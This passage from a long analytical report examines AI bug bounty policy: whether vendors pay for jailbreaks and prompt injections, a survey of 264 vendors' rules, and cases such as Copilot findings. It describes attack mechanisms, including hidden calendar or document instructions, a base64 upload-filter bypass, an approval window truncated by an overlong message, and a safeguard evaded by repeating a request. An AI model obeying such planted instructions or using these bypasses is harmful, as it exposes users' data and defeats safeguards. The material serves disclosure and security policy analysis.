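A judgment can also become outdated as the product changes. Fogel said that a prompt injection which once produced a bad answer can now trigger a chain of actions. Some vendors might accept that risk because they limit their agents to a list of approved commands, but Poireault reports Fogel saying that such lists had made some attacks easier, since the commands the attacker needed were already approved. A vendor can also underestimate the danger by judging an agent on its results against direct attacks alone.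 TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

A report can therefore contain new information about the risk even when the behavior is already known. Ordinary bounty programs already have a way to handle this. For example, a program may know that one of its links can send visitors to any website but consider this minor. A researcher then combines the link with another flaw to mount a serious attack. HackerOne says the program should reassess the known flaw, and that any top program would pay the person who first reported it.

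### A broad entry and a narrow one

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads customers' email, files and calendars. It could put either of these entries on its list of known issues:

- **Broad entry:** The assistant may follow instructions hidden in content it reads.
- **Narrow entry:** Text in a calendar invitation can make the assistant email the day's appointments to an outside address without approval. Internal testers found this on March 3. Engineers plan to add an approval step in June.

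In April a researcher reports the calendar attack with different wording. The report is a duplicate under either entry, and few people would object. Another researcher hides instructions in a shared document and makes the assistant delete a customer's files. Only the broad entry covers this attack, and the planned approval step for outgoing email wouldn't prevent it.

In July, after the company has added the approval step, a third researcher finds a way around it. The hidden text makes the assistant write such a long message that the approval window cuts off the recipient's address, and the customer approves the message without seeing it. Under the broad entry, the company could still close the report as known because the assistant followed hidden instructions, even though the approval window is ordinary software that an engineer could probably fix that afternoon. Under the narrow entry,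 the researcher has bypassed a completed fix, which HackerOne's standards treat as a new vulnerability that earns its own bounty.

The company has a good reason to publish only the broad entry in March, because the narrow one would give attackers a working method three months before the fix. It could use the broad entry to warn customers and keep the narrow one in its private tracker. It could then use the tracker to decide whether a report is a duplicate, and show the researcher the date of the entry. Google has published a list of known issues for Antigravity, its AI coding tool.

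A company can write narrow known-limitation entries more easily for an agent than for a plain chatbot, because an agent has identifiable parts, such as the calendar, the email tool and the approval window. A jailbreak of a plain chatbot involves no such parts, so the company would again have to decide which jailbreaks are duplicates. The known-limitation argument is therefore more convincing for ordinary jailbreaks than for attacks on agents.

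## Why critics say vendors avoid paying for what they cannot fix

The company in the last example could make its exclusion broad or narrow, and the researchers had no say. Critics object to that arrangement as much as to any single exclusion. A vendor writes the list of flaws it won't pay for and decides which reports fall under it, and a longer list saves the vendor work and embarrassment. Critics add that a flaw nobody can fix is still a flaw, and that researchers who earn nothing for reporting one will do something else with it.

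### Who writes the list and who grades the reports

GitHub's bounty rules leave a lot to the company's judgment. GitHub acknowledges that hidden text in places such as repository files may influence its Copilot coding assistant, but it won't pay for a report that shows only that. A report may qualify if it demonstrates a concrete security impact, such as exposing data from another repository, and many critics would set much the same requirement.

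By that standard, PromptArmor, a security company, seemed to have a good case. It reported that hidden instructions could make Copilot's new command-line version run malicious commands without the user's approval. GitHub replied that it had validated the findings but considered them "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk", so it paid nothing for them. It added that it might make the feature stricter later. GitHub may have had a good reason for rating the risk so low, but none appears in the reply PromptArmor quotes.

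Tenable, another security company, met a similar refusal in 2025. Its *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* tells readers not to expect a fix, because the vendor believes an existing feature, Workspace Trust, should mitigate the attack. The vendor had a better argument in this case, since the victim had to inadvertently approve some of the actions. The earlier report was refused because the issue was known and supposedly minor, and Tenable's because the vendor thought users already had adequate protection. The vendor did not say in either case that a fix was impossible.

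Critics make the same complaint about much more dangerous findings. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often against rubrics that outsiders can't see. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to grade low. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, and he says that even with his contacts, the companies dispute severity and set their own timetables for improving safeguards. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. Both know the process firsthand, but people who do this work would gain from the changes they propose.

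### A flaw with no fix is still a flaw

The fixability argument explains why an engineer can't close a jailbreak report, but critics say it doesn't explain why vendors sell the product. Piao and colleagues say statements from OpenAI and Google suggest that vendors are shipping products "they acknowledge can never be fixed, or at least not directly". They compare this to the early software industry, whose approach the security engineer Ross Anderson summed up as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three".

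A carmaker that can't repair brakes that sometimes fail in heavy rain can still tell drivers to stay home when it rains, or stop selling the car. The lack of a repair makes both steps more urgent. Similarly, an AI vendor that can't fix a flaw could warn customers not to give an agent access to private files while it reads email from strangers, or it could hold the feature back. David C, who largely accepts the vendors' view of prompt injection, likewise thinks some systems shouldn't use a language model at all.

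The usual definitions support the critics here. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition doesn't mention whether the flaw can be fixed, and the CVE Program's rules don't depend on a fix either.

Vendors have a decent reply when the only harm is the text itself. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar of abusive messages. On that view, a chatbot that writes a story about car theft has no security flaw to fix. The comparison doesn't help vendors much when the harm comes from an agent's actions, such as emailing a customer's files to a stranger.

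People get used to warnings, which weakens any defense that vendors have warned them, as OpenAI has about prompt injection. The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied the phrase "normalization of deviance" to AI, meaning that an organization comes to accept an unsafe practice because nothing terrible has happened yet. Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, shares the worry and asked in 2025 whether anyone would care about these attacks until one caused enough economic harm to make headlines.

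Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the fixability argument, saying that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They also dispute Google's claim that the work has to be long-term, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, vendors are refusing to pay for reports they could act on. Otherwise, vendors know of a danger they can't remove and ought to tell people about it.

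Either way, the vendor can use the report, which is a reason to read it and perhaps to warn customers. But the vendor could do both without paying, so the argument for payment depends more on what researchers do when they aren't paid.

### What researchers do instead

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University, says that many researchers who find flaws in general-purpose AI don't report them, or tell only one developer when others have the same problem. Money is one reason, but researchers also lack legal protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that trying to produce harmful output breaks the developers' usage policies. When a vendor excludes jailbreaks from its security program, the program's promise not to take legal action may not cover jailbreak research.

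Other researchers publish their findings, and Longpre and colleagues say that many jailbreaks end up on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes a more careful disclosure by Håkon Måløy, of an attack on Microsoft's assistant that had no full fix. He explained the mechanism in detail but withheld the exact wording of his prompt. He reasoned that organizations could take precautions if they knew about the attack, while his silence would leave them just as exposed. Måløy hadn't given up on the official route, since Microsoft assigned a CVE to another of his Copilot findings that year.

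A researcher could also sell a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's own warning that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may turn to the black market. They give no example of a sale, so this remains only a plausible risk.

Vendors reply that people can report model behavior through other channels, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried some of them. They found that Google's in-product feedback function let users give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but not describe the method behind it. Users also got no acknowledgment. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, tells researchers to email model issues to a safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response to this very serious report, though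 one email doesn't establish how SpaceXAI treats others.

OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for some jailbreaks involving biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Researchers have to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss their findings, "even resolved ones", without its consent. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave found similar objections on the forum Hacker News, where one user interested in this work thought the agreement was a lot to ask. They suggest capable testers may already be staying away, though a few forum comments are weak evidence for that.

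### John Russell's four reports on Copilot

In January 2026 the security engineer John Russell published four findings about Microsoft Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. The security vendor TecnetOne gives the fuller account of the dispute. Two of the four, counting direct and indirect prompt injection separately, were ways to make Copilot reveal its system prompt.

Russell also found a way around Copilot's block on certain types of file. He converted a forbidden file into base64, a standard encoding that represents any data as ordinary characters, and uploaded it as plain text. He could then reconstruct the file inside the session. Finally, he found that he could run commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses.

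Microsoft judged the reports against its "bug bar", its published criteria for what counts as a vulnerability. It concluded that Russell had not crossed a security boundary, gained extra privileges or reached data he wasn't allowed to see, and that the effects stayed within the user's own session. According to HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026), Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

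As TecnetOne reports it, Microsoft's argument was about harm and boundaries. Other experts made the known-limitation argument, and added that nobody could eliminate prompt injection without making the assistant much less useful. An expert more sympathetic to Russell recalled a Word document with an invisible prompt that made Copilot behave erratically and crash.

Russell answered that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs. If every language model had this limitation, he argued, Claude should have failed too, so the fault lay in Microsoft's validation. (That same week, HackingPassion notes, Microsoft made Claude models available by default inside Copilot for most business customers.) The comparison is good evidence that Microsoft could have blocked those inputs. It doesn't show that Claude would have refused a reworded version or address Microsoft's point that nobody was harmed.

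Microsoft probably had the better argument on one finding, the system prompt that Russell extracted. OWASP says that a leaked system prompt is not a vulnerability in itself. A leak is dangerous if the prompt contains sensitive data or if the application relies on it to enforce security rules, and an attacker can often work out the prompt's rules without a leak by watching how the model responds. TecnetOne doesn't mention any secrets in the prompt that Russell extracted.

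The upload bypass is harder to dismiss. Microsoft had restricted file uploads for security reasons, and Russell got around the restriction with base64, an encoding any programmer would recognize. A filter could presumably check for base64, but a user could then try another encoding. Microsoft might say that the user only got a file past a filter in his own session, but whether that is harmless depends on what the filter was for.

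Microsoft had already handled a more impressive sandbox finding, in which the security company Eye Security gained root access, meaning full administrative control, inside Copilot's container. The researchers found no useful files and saw no way out, and they concluded that they had gained "absolutely nothing". Microsoft fixed the flaw and rated it moderate. It pays only for important and critical flaws, so the researchers received an acknowledgment but no money. If root access was only a moderate flaw, running ordinary commands was unlikely to earn a reward. The case also shows that Microsoft doesn't pay for every flaw it can fix.

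Microsoft did patch another Copilot flaw that month, on January 13, five months after researchers at Varonis reported it. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that a single click on a malicious link could make the consumer version of Copilot send the victim's personal data to an attacker. HackingPassion adds that Copilot's safeguard checked only the first attempt, so the attack worked if the prompt told Copilot to do everything twice. This attack also relied on a model following instructions it should have ignored, but it took data out of a victim's account, so Microsoft was applying its boundary rule fairly consistently.

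That rule assumes that the person typing owns the session. In August, Lahav (2026) showed in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* how that assumption could fail. When a user asked Copilot about a malicious document, an unseen attacker could take over the conversation, send further prompts and read the replies, and the attack could lead to an escape from the sandbox. A trick that is harmless when the session's owner uses it may therefore become useful to somebody who has broken in. Vendors should look again at old reports they closed under that rule, although Lahav's finding doesn't retroactively make Russell's reports vulnerabilities.

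### What critics would put in its place

More than 30 researchers proposed an alternative in 2025. Some of them had found a flaw in OpenAI's GPT-3.5, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. The proposal's lead author, Shayne Longpre of MIT, called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West".

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a plan in which researchers would submit a standard report and follow good-faith rules, such as protecting users' privacy. Companies would promise not to sue them or ban their accounts. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports between companies and keep a public record of known flaws and how developers had responded. The center matters because a flaw in one model often appears in others with similar training data or designs, so a researcher who tells only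 one company may leave the others exposed.

These measures would make it harder for a vendor to ignore a report, without requiring anyone to pay a bounty. A public record would also let outsiders check a claim that an issue was already known. HackerOne endorsed coordinated disclosure with legal protection, though it has a commercial interest because it sells the services companies use to receive such reports.

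Longpre and colleagues built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts and comparing 12 existing systems. They found that only three of the 12 let people report anonymously, and that the forms had between seven and 53 fields. Developers told them that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it and where the person was, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open-ended box. Reports lack some of these details because the forms didn't ask for them, which bears on the vendors' complaint that jailbreaks are hard to reproduce.

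The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and shows others only when they are relevant. Mark Jaycox, who co-wrote Google's explanation for excluding jailbreaks, also co-wrote the FLARE-AI paper, so the two sides have more in common than it might seem. But the tool can't force vendors to act. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) acknowledges that only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly from the tool when it launched in July.

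Barton-Cooper and Gleave do want researchers to be paid. They ask developers to run bounty programs all year, publish their severity rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once a fix was in place or a set period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected companies sooner. Eventually an independent clearinghouse would grade the reports and pay for them from a fund supplied by the companies. It would be modeled on CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated software vulnerability reports since 1988. A vendor couldn't avoid a payment by calling a jailbreak known or unfixable, because the clearinghouse would decide, but vendors would still have to agree to fund it.

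Piao and colleagues recommend that, even if bounties don't cover harmful content, vendors at least monitor it through a dedicated channel and share enough data for outside researchers to study the harm.

### Whether the motive is money

The figures make it hard to believe the simplest version of the critics' charge, that vendors exclude jailbreaks to save on rewards. Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* in spring 2026 that OpenAI's security program had rewarded 417 bugs since it opened and had paid an average of $590.95 over the previous three months. At that average, all 417 would have cost about $246,000, probably less than OpenAI spends on one senior engineer in a year. Jailbreaks might cost more because there are so many of them, but even 10,000 at the same average would come to $5.9 million, and OpenAI could set a budget and stop when it ran out. OpenAI also raised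 its typical security rewards sharply in November, which a company trying to save on bounties would be unlikely to do.

Saving staff time is a more plausible motive. At the $150 per report assumed earlier, reviewing four worthless reports costs slightly more than paying one average reward. Vendors' exceptions fit this explanation quite well. Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, far more than most ordinary flaws earn, but few people can find one and the company chooses who may take part, so its staff have time to read those reports carefully.

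Vendors may also want to avoid admitting to a specific flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part, and cite a warning by legal scholars that a record of a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. OpenAI later backed away from the bill, and Anthropic had opposed it from the start. The testimony is evidence that OpenAI worries about liability, but it doesn't show that this worry shaped its bounty rules. Ignoring reports is also legally risky, since a company that never replied to a clear warning might look worse in court than one that investigated.

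The programs' terms give this suspicion some support. The bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks pay researchers but forbid disclosure. Anthropic's newer channel for cyberattack jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model pays nothing but allows disclosure once the timing is agreed. Anthropic set up that channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure led to the change. Some of the secrecy has an innocent explanation, since a prompt that extracts weapons instructions may still work on another company's model after Anthropic has blocked it. That risk justifies withholding the prompt, but it is a weaker reason to stop a researcher from ever mentioning that the jailbreak existed.

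Some evidence also counts against the idea that vendors would rather not know. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger recalls reporting a way to steal data from Microsoft's Bing chatbot through images in 2023. Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address the problem, and many others followed with fixes. OpenAI has also publicly warned about prompt injection, although a general admission carries less legal and reputational risk than a dated report of a particular failure.

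The evidence on motive consists of vendors' statements, payouts and incentives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who make the accusation most forcefully, argue from incentives and their own experience. They cite no internal document in which a company says it excluded jailbreaks to avoid paying or creating a record.

Critics can object to the effect of nonpayment without proving a motive. GitHub, for example, validated a finding from PromptArmor but didn't pay for it. It is much less certain how many researchers have stopped looking for or reporting problems because of such decisions, since unfiled reports are hard to count and most of the evidence is testimony from researchers. Payment wouldn't recover all the missing reports, either. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know reporting channels existed.

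## Whether programs really apply fixability as their test

The published rules of bug bounty programs follow a fixability test only loosely, though vendors and critics both tend to assume that fixability decides what a program pays for. Vendors say they exclude model behavior because no engineer can patch it, and critics mostly attack that reason. If fixability were the test, programs would accept flaws that engineers can remove and reject flaws they can only make rarer. But many programs accept attacks that nobody knows how to stop completely, as long as the attack hurts somebody.

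### What 264 vendors put in writing

The broadest evidence comes from Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, who followed the policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. They took the vendors from nine categories of AI product tracked by Gartner, a market research firm, and counted each company once. The list includes makers of large models, of apps that use those models and of tools for training them, but not companies that only put a chatbot on their website.

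The researchers searched each vendor's website, the main bounty platforms and the wider web for the vendor's rules on reporting flaws. They found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the 264 vendors, or 36%. The other 168 had a document, ranging from a long bounty policy to an email address with a few lines of text. About 40% of all the vendors ran a bounty.

Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws, so the findings on scope come from a small group. The researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 short units and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently sorted the same 100 units and agreed far more often than chance would explain. The researchers also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes, starting in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty.

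They extracted 140 statements from the current policies that a kind of AI flaw was in or out of scope. The table gives their counts for nine of the 18 kinds. Model extraction means copying a model or its secrets. Data poisoning means slipping harmful examples into the data a model learns from. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gives a wrong output.

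| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

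(Piao and colleagues give two different percentages for harmful output, 45% and 42%, and for hallucination, 17% and 14%. The shares here come straight from their counts.)

These numbers are small. If two of the eight vendors that exclude jailbreaks changed their policies, six would exclude them and five would accept them. Still, the order of the rows shows that vendors nearly always accept a flaw they describe by what the attacker gains, such as another customer's data, and are much less likely to accept one they describe by what the model says.

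Fixability doesn't explain that order well. No vendor has a complete fix for either jailbreaks or prompt injections, yet most vendors that mention prompt injection accept it, while most that mention jailbreaks don't. Fixability also fits poorly with how vendors treat adversarial examples. Four of the five vendors that mention such attacks accept them, even though Piao and colleagues cite research finding neural networks too complex to make fully secure.

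A defender of the theory could answer that a prompt injection usually does its damage through ordinary software, which engineers can restrict even if the model can still be fooled, and that some model extraction is simply theft from a badly secured server. That is a fair point, so the counts alone can't show whether programs apply fixability as their test. Harm and fixability tend to go together, because an attack that reaches someone's files has to pass through a tool, and engineers can restrict what the tool does.

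The survey also covers only vendors' written policies, not what they paid. Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, had a policy that didn't mention AI flaws, but it had patched one that let attackers use prompt injection to run any command. Another 114 vendors had policies that didn't mention AI flaws, and some of them presumably accept AI reports under their general rules. Ten vendors ran private programs whose scope the researchers couldn't see.

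### The reasons vendors give

When vendors explained why they excluded an AI flaw, they seldom said that they couldn't patch it. Piao and colleagues counted these reasons:

- **No demonstrable impact (8 vendors).** Asana, which makes project management software, excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact".
- **Expected behavior (7).** The travel site Skyscanner called some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models".
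- **Not reproducible (5).** Meta turned away problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced".
- **Low risk (4).** GitHub accepted the risk as a trade-off between security and usability.
- **No patch possible (2).** OpenAI said that such issues can't be fixed directly.

These figures count mentions rather than vendors, since one vendor may give several reasons. Only two of the 26 mentions concern the lack of a patch, while 12 concern lack of impact or low risk. The seven mentions of expected behavior are closer to the version of the known-limitation argument in which a vendor has decided to tolerate what its product does. That argument is therefore more common in written policies than the fixability argument.

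Someone who finds a new jailbreak is much more likely to encounter the fixability argument than two mentions in 26 would suggest, because the two vendors that make it run some of the most widely used chatbots in the world. One is OpenAI, and the other is probably Google, since the researchers quote Google's statement that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible. When the researchers matched vendors to a public database of AI incidents, OpenAI alone accounted for about a fifth of the company mentions.

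OpenAI and Google also train their own models, so they know firsthand how little one round of retraining may achieve. Many other vendors build on someone else's model. They can't retrain it, so they have little reason to discuss whether retraining would work. They can simply say that a report shows no impact on their own product.

Nine of the vendors that had added AI flaws to an existing policy listed what they excluded without giving reasons. When vendors do give reasons, these can overlap, since a company may call a behavior "expected" because it has given up on changing it. GitHub instead cites a trade-off, which implies that it could reduce the risk but thinks the product would suffer too much.

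Even the two vendors that make the fixability argument don't rely on it alone. Brown and Jaycox list it last among Google's three reasons, and OpenAI made an exception for output with a verifiable security impact without requiring that the model itself be fixable.

### Paying for the harm, whatever the cause

If insufficient impact is already the most common reason for rejecting reports, a program could make impact its only test. It would pay according to the harm an attack can do, whether the cause is in the code or in the model's weights. Piao and colleagues call this an "outcome-oriented perspective".

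A vendor runs a bounty to learn how its customers can be harmed, so it makes sense to pay more for reports of bigger losses. A customer whose private messages end up with a stranger has lost the same thing whatever method the attacker used.

A researcher can also observe harm directly. She can show that an email from a stranger made an agent send out a customer's files, but she usually can't tell whether the vendor's engineers know how to prevent it. Under a fixability rule, she has to do the work before learning whether her finding meets the main condition for payment. The vendor knows whether it can prevent the problem, and it also decides whether the finding qualifies.

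A fixability rule can also produce odd results over time. Suppose a vendor refuses to pay for reports of prompt injections for three years because nobody can stop them, and then its engineers find a reliable defense. Under the rule, the vendor would start paying just as the danger was falling. Under a harm rule, it would have paid most during the three years when customers were most exposed.

Piao and colleagues found public reward information on AI flaws for 33 bounties. Twenty used the same severity levels and prices for AI flaws as for any other flaw. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, often because the vendor considered its AI products core assets, and four paid less.

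But a harm rule wouldn't settle which reports are duplicates. If an attacker can use any of forty differently worded emails to steal the contents of the same mailbox, the vendor still has to decide whether it owes one reward or forty. The rule is also hard to apply to a chatbot that only produces text.

A vendor that took the rule literally would have to pay for much more than security flaws. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to vendors in their sample, yet only about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database depends heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates the share of newsworthy problems, but the gap is still wide. When vendors ask for "impact", they nearly always mean unauthorized access to data, an account or a system. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical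 advice might do more harm than a leaked calendar, but few programs would pay for a report of it. Skyscanner is unusual in giving researchers sample queries for testing whether its AI is biased.

### What Google's AI program pays for

Google's current rules are closer to a harm test than one might expect from its arguments about jailbreaks. When it opened a separate AI program in October 2025, it sorted most eligible flaws by their result. "Rogue actions", in which an attack changes a victim's account or data, are at the top of the list. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples, both using prompt injection. One planted instruction makes Google Home unlock a door, and another makes the model summarize all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker. Researchers had already used a poisoned calendar event in a similar attack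 to open smart shutters and turn off the lights, according to OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*.

Rewards start at $500 and depend on what a flaw lets an attacker do and how important the product is. SecurityWeek reports that a flaw that allows rogue actions can earn up to $20,000 in a flagship product, such as the Gemini app or the AI features of Google Search, and up to $15,000 in a standard one, such as the developer tool AI Studio. A flaw that lets an attacker steal sensitive data can earn up to $15,000 in either tier and $10,000 in Google's lesser products. According to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, a flaw that helps an attacker run a phishing scam or steal a model earns at most $5,000, and bonuses can raise the largest award to $30,000.

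News reports disagreed about whether this program covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek listed prompt injections among the exclusions, along with jailbreaks, while OODA Loop's summary said Google pays for all of them. Google's examples show that neither description is quite right, because the name of the technique doesn't determine whether Google will pay. Planted text that unlocks a door qualifies, but Google directs users who talk Gemini into a forbidden answer to the product's feedback button.

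Google had never insisted on a complete fix for this kind of report. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which used to cover AI, distinguish security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". For abuse risks, Google wanted protections that would prevent large-scale exploitation, and it often left the feature switched on. So it was willing to pay for information that led only to a mitigation. According to Brown and Jaycox, AI reports in the program's first year led to mitigations about as often as reports across all of Google's bounties.

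Ease of repair doesn't explain the differences in what Google pays. The same hidden sentence, exploiting the same weakness in the same model, is worth more in a flagship product than in a minor one, and more if it changes an account than if it helps with phishing. Fixability may well be part of the reason Google pays for the unlocked door, since an engineer can make the speaker ask for confirmation.

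Google also paid more than $890,000 through its AI bounty program in 2025, about 5% of its bounty total, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only event in Tokyo where researchers filed over 70 reports and earned more than $400,000. Some of that money presumably went to reports of ordinary coding errors in AI products, so the totals don't show how much Google paid for reports of model manipulation.

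### What OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays for

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that could cause real harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. Its main category covers indirect prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent at least half the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of other harmful actions by its agents if the researcher can show "plausible and material harm", and reports of ways around its account bans and limits on automation.

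The rules for these categories do not require a patch. A strict fixability test would have excluded prompt injection, the main category, because OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it.

OpenAI tests for fixability only when a flaw is outside the list, in which case the researcher has to show a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Remedies also count toward the top reward of $7,500, which goes to consistently reproducible, high-severity reports with a clear set of recommended steps or mitigations, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Since a mitigation is enough, OpenAI doesn't require a complete fix even for this reward.

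OpenAI accepts reports of model output that reveals proprietary information related to the model's reasoning, and of the listed categories, this one is particularly hard to explain by fixability. A researcher could presumably get such output in her own session by persuading the model to disclose what it should withhold, which is very close to a jailbreak. No other user is harmed, and retraining the model to resist one wording might leave others that work. The obvious difference is that the secret belongs to OpenAI. Piao and colleagues suspect that vendors accept reports of model extraction for a similar reason, since a copied model is lost intellectual property.

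The 50% threshold, however, can't come from a pure harm test. Suppose an attacker sends a malicious email to 10,000 people who use an agent, and the agent obeys it 5% of the time. The attacker gets into 500 mailboxes, but the success rate is far below OpenAI's minimum. The threshold makes triage easier, but it excludes some attacks that would be well worth an attacker's time.

OpenAI's November 2026 changes applied to its separate security bounty and left this distinction in place. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can earn up to $172,000 with bonuses. Pogorelec also describes a loyalty scheme and short campaigns for testing new features, but mentions no change in how OpenAI treats jailbreaks or other model behavior. If the safety bounty's maximum is still $7,500, the best report of a hijacked agent earns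 a quarter of the base maximum for a critical security flaw. OpenAI moves reports between the two programs, so an attack on an agent that also exposes a conventional security hole might earn the higher rate.

### Which test best predicts payment

Harm and fixability often go together, so the most useful cases are those with only one of the two. The table lists five, including the car-theft story from the invented jailbreak report and the root access that outside researchers gained inside Microsoft's Copilot container.

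| Report | Can engineers remove the cause? | Who could lose by it? | Does the program pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes an agent leak a user's files, and works most of the time | No, but they can limit the damage | The user | Yes, at Google and OpenAI |
| A model reveals proprietary information about its reasoning | Probably not completely | The vendor | Yes, at OpenAI |
| A researcher gains root access in an isolated container that holds nothing useful | Yes, and Microsoft did | Nobody, as far as the researchers could tell | No |
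| A chatbot tells a story that explains car theft | No | Possibly a stranger, later | No |
| A universal jailbreak yields help with a biological weapon | Not reliably | Potentially a great many people | Not in OpenAI's public programs |

Impact correctly predicts the first three rows, where fixability fails, and also the fourth if the steps are easy to find elsewhere. It is the best single predictor of what programs say they will pay for, as long as "impact" is used in the vendors' narrow sense, which is that an attacker gets something belonging to a user or to the vendor.

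Reproducibility is a separate test. A program may reject a harmful attack because it succeeds too rarely, but a jailbreak that works every time is still out of scope. Bug bounties outside AI also ask for proof. Google's bounties for Android and Chrome now prioritize "concrete proof that a bug exists", as quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

Impact alone can't explain why OpenAI keeps jailbreaks that elicit help with biological weapons out of its public bounty programs. Such a weapon could do far more harm than a leaked mailbox, and OpenAI evidently agrees, since it offers selected researchers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in a private bounty. It probably excludes these reports from the public programs partly for secrecy and partly to avoid sorting through weak ones. But the vendors' argument that the supply of jailbreaks is endless is also strongest in this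 case, because the danger lies in the text itself and no approval step can contain it.

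## How far model behavior can be fixed

The claim that jailbreaks are endless and the broader claim that nobody can fix a model's behavior are both technical, and both depend on what counts as a fix. A vendor that receives a report could block the reported prompt. It could also stop other attacks that use the same trick, including ones nobody has written yet. Or it could change the software around the model so that a successful attack can't do much damage.

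In the hypothetical jailbreak report, the engineers blocked the reported input but not other inputs of the same kind. They couldn't contain the harm because the harm was the text the model produced. Requiring approval before an agent sends files does contain the harm, though the agent is still as easy to fool.

Engineers can block a single prompt the same day it is reported by adding its exact wording to a filter, and hardly any honest user will notice. But this achieves little, because an attacker can reword the prompt just as quickly.

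Changing the model's standing instructions is almost as fast, and it targets a whole class of attacks. For example, a developer can mark which text is untrusted, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested both methods. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defense succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers, who included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke or badly weakened all 12 defenses they examined, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks.

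### Retraining on attacks

To retrain an agent against prompt injection, developers usually run an automated attacker against it in a simulated environment. They keep every attack that works and train the agent to finish the user's task despite it. They hope the agent will learn to ignore planted instructions in general, not only the ones it has seen.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *PIPETTE* whether collecting more attacks makes an agent safer. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 simulated tasks. Each tool is a language model that learns by trial and error, earning a reward when an attack works. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

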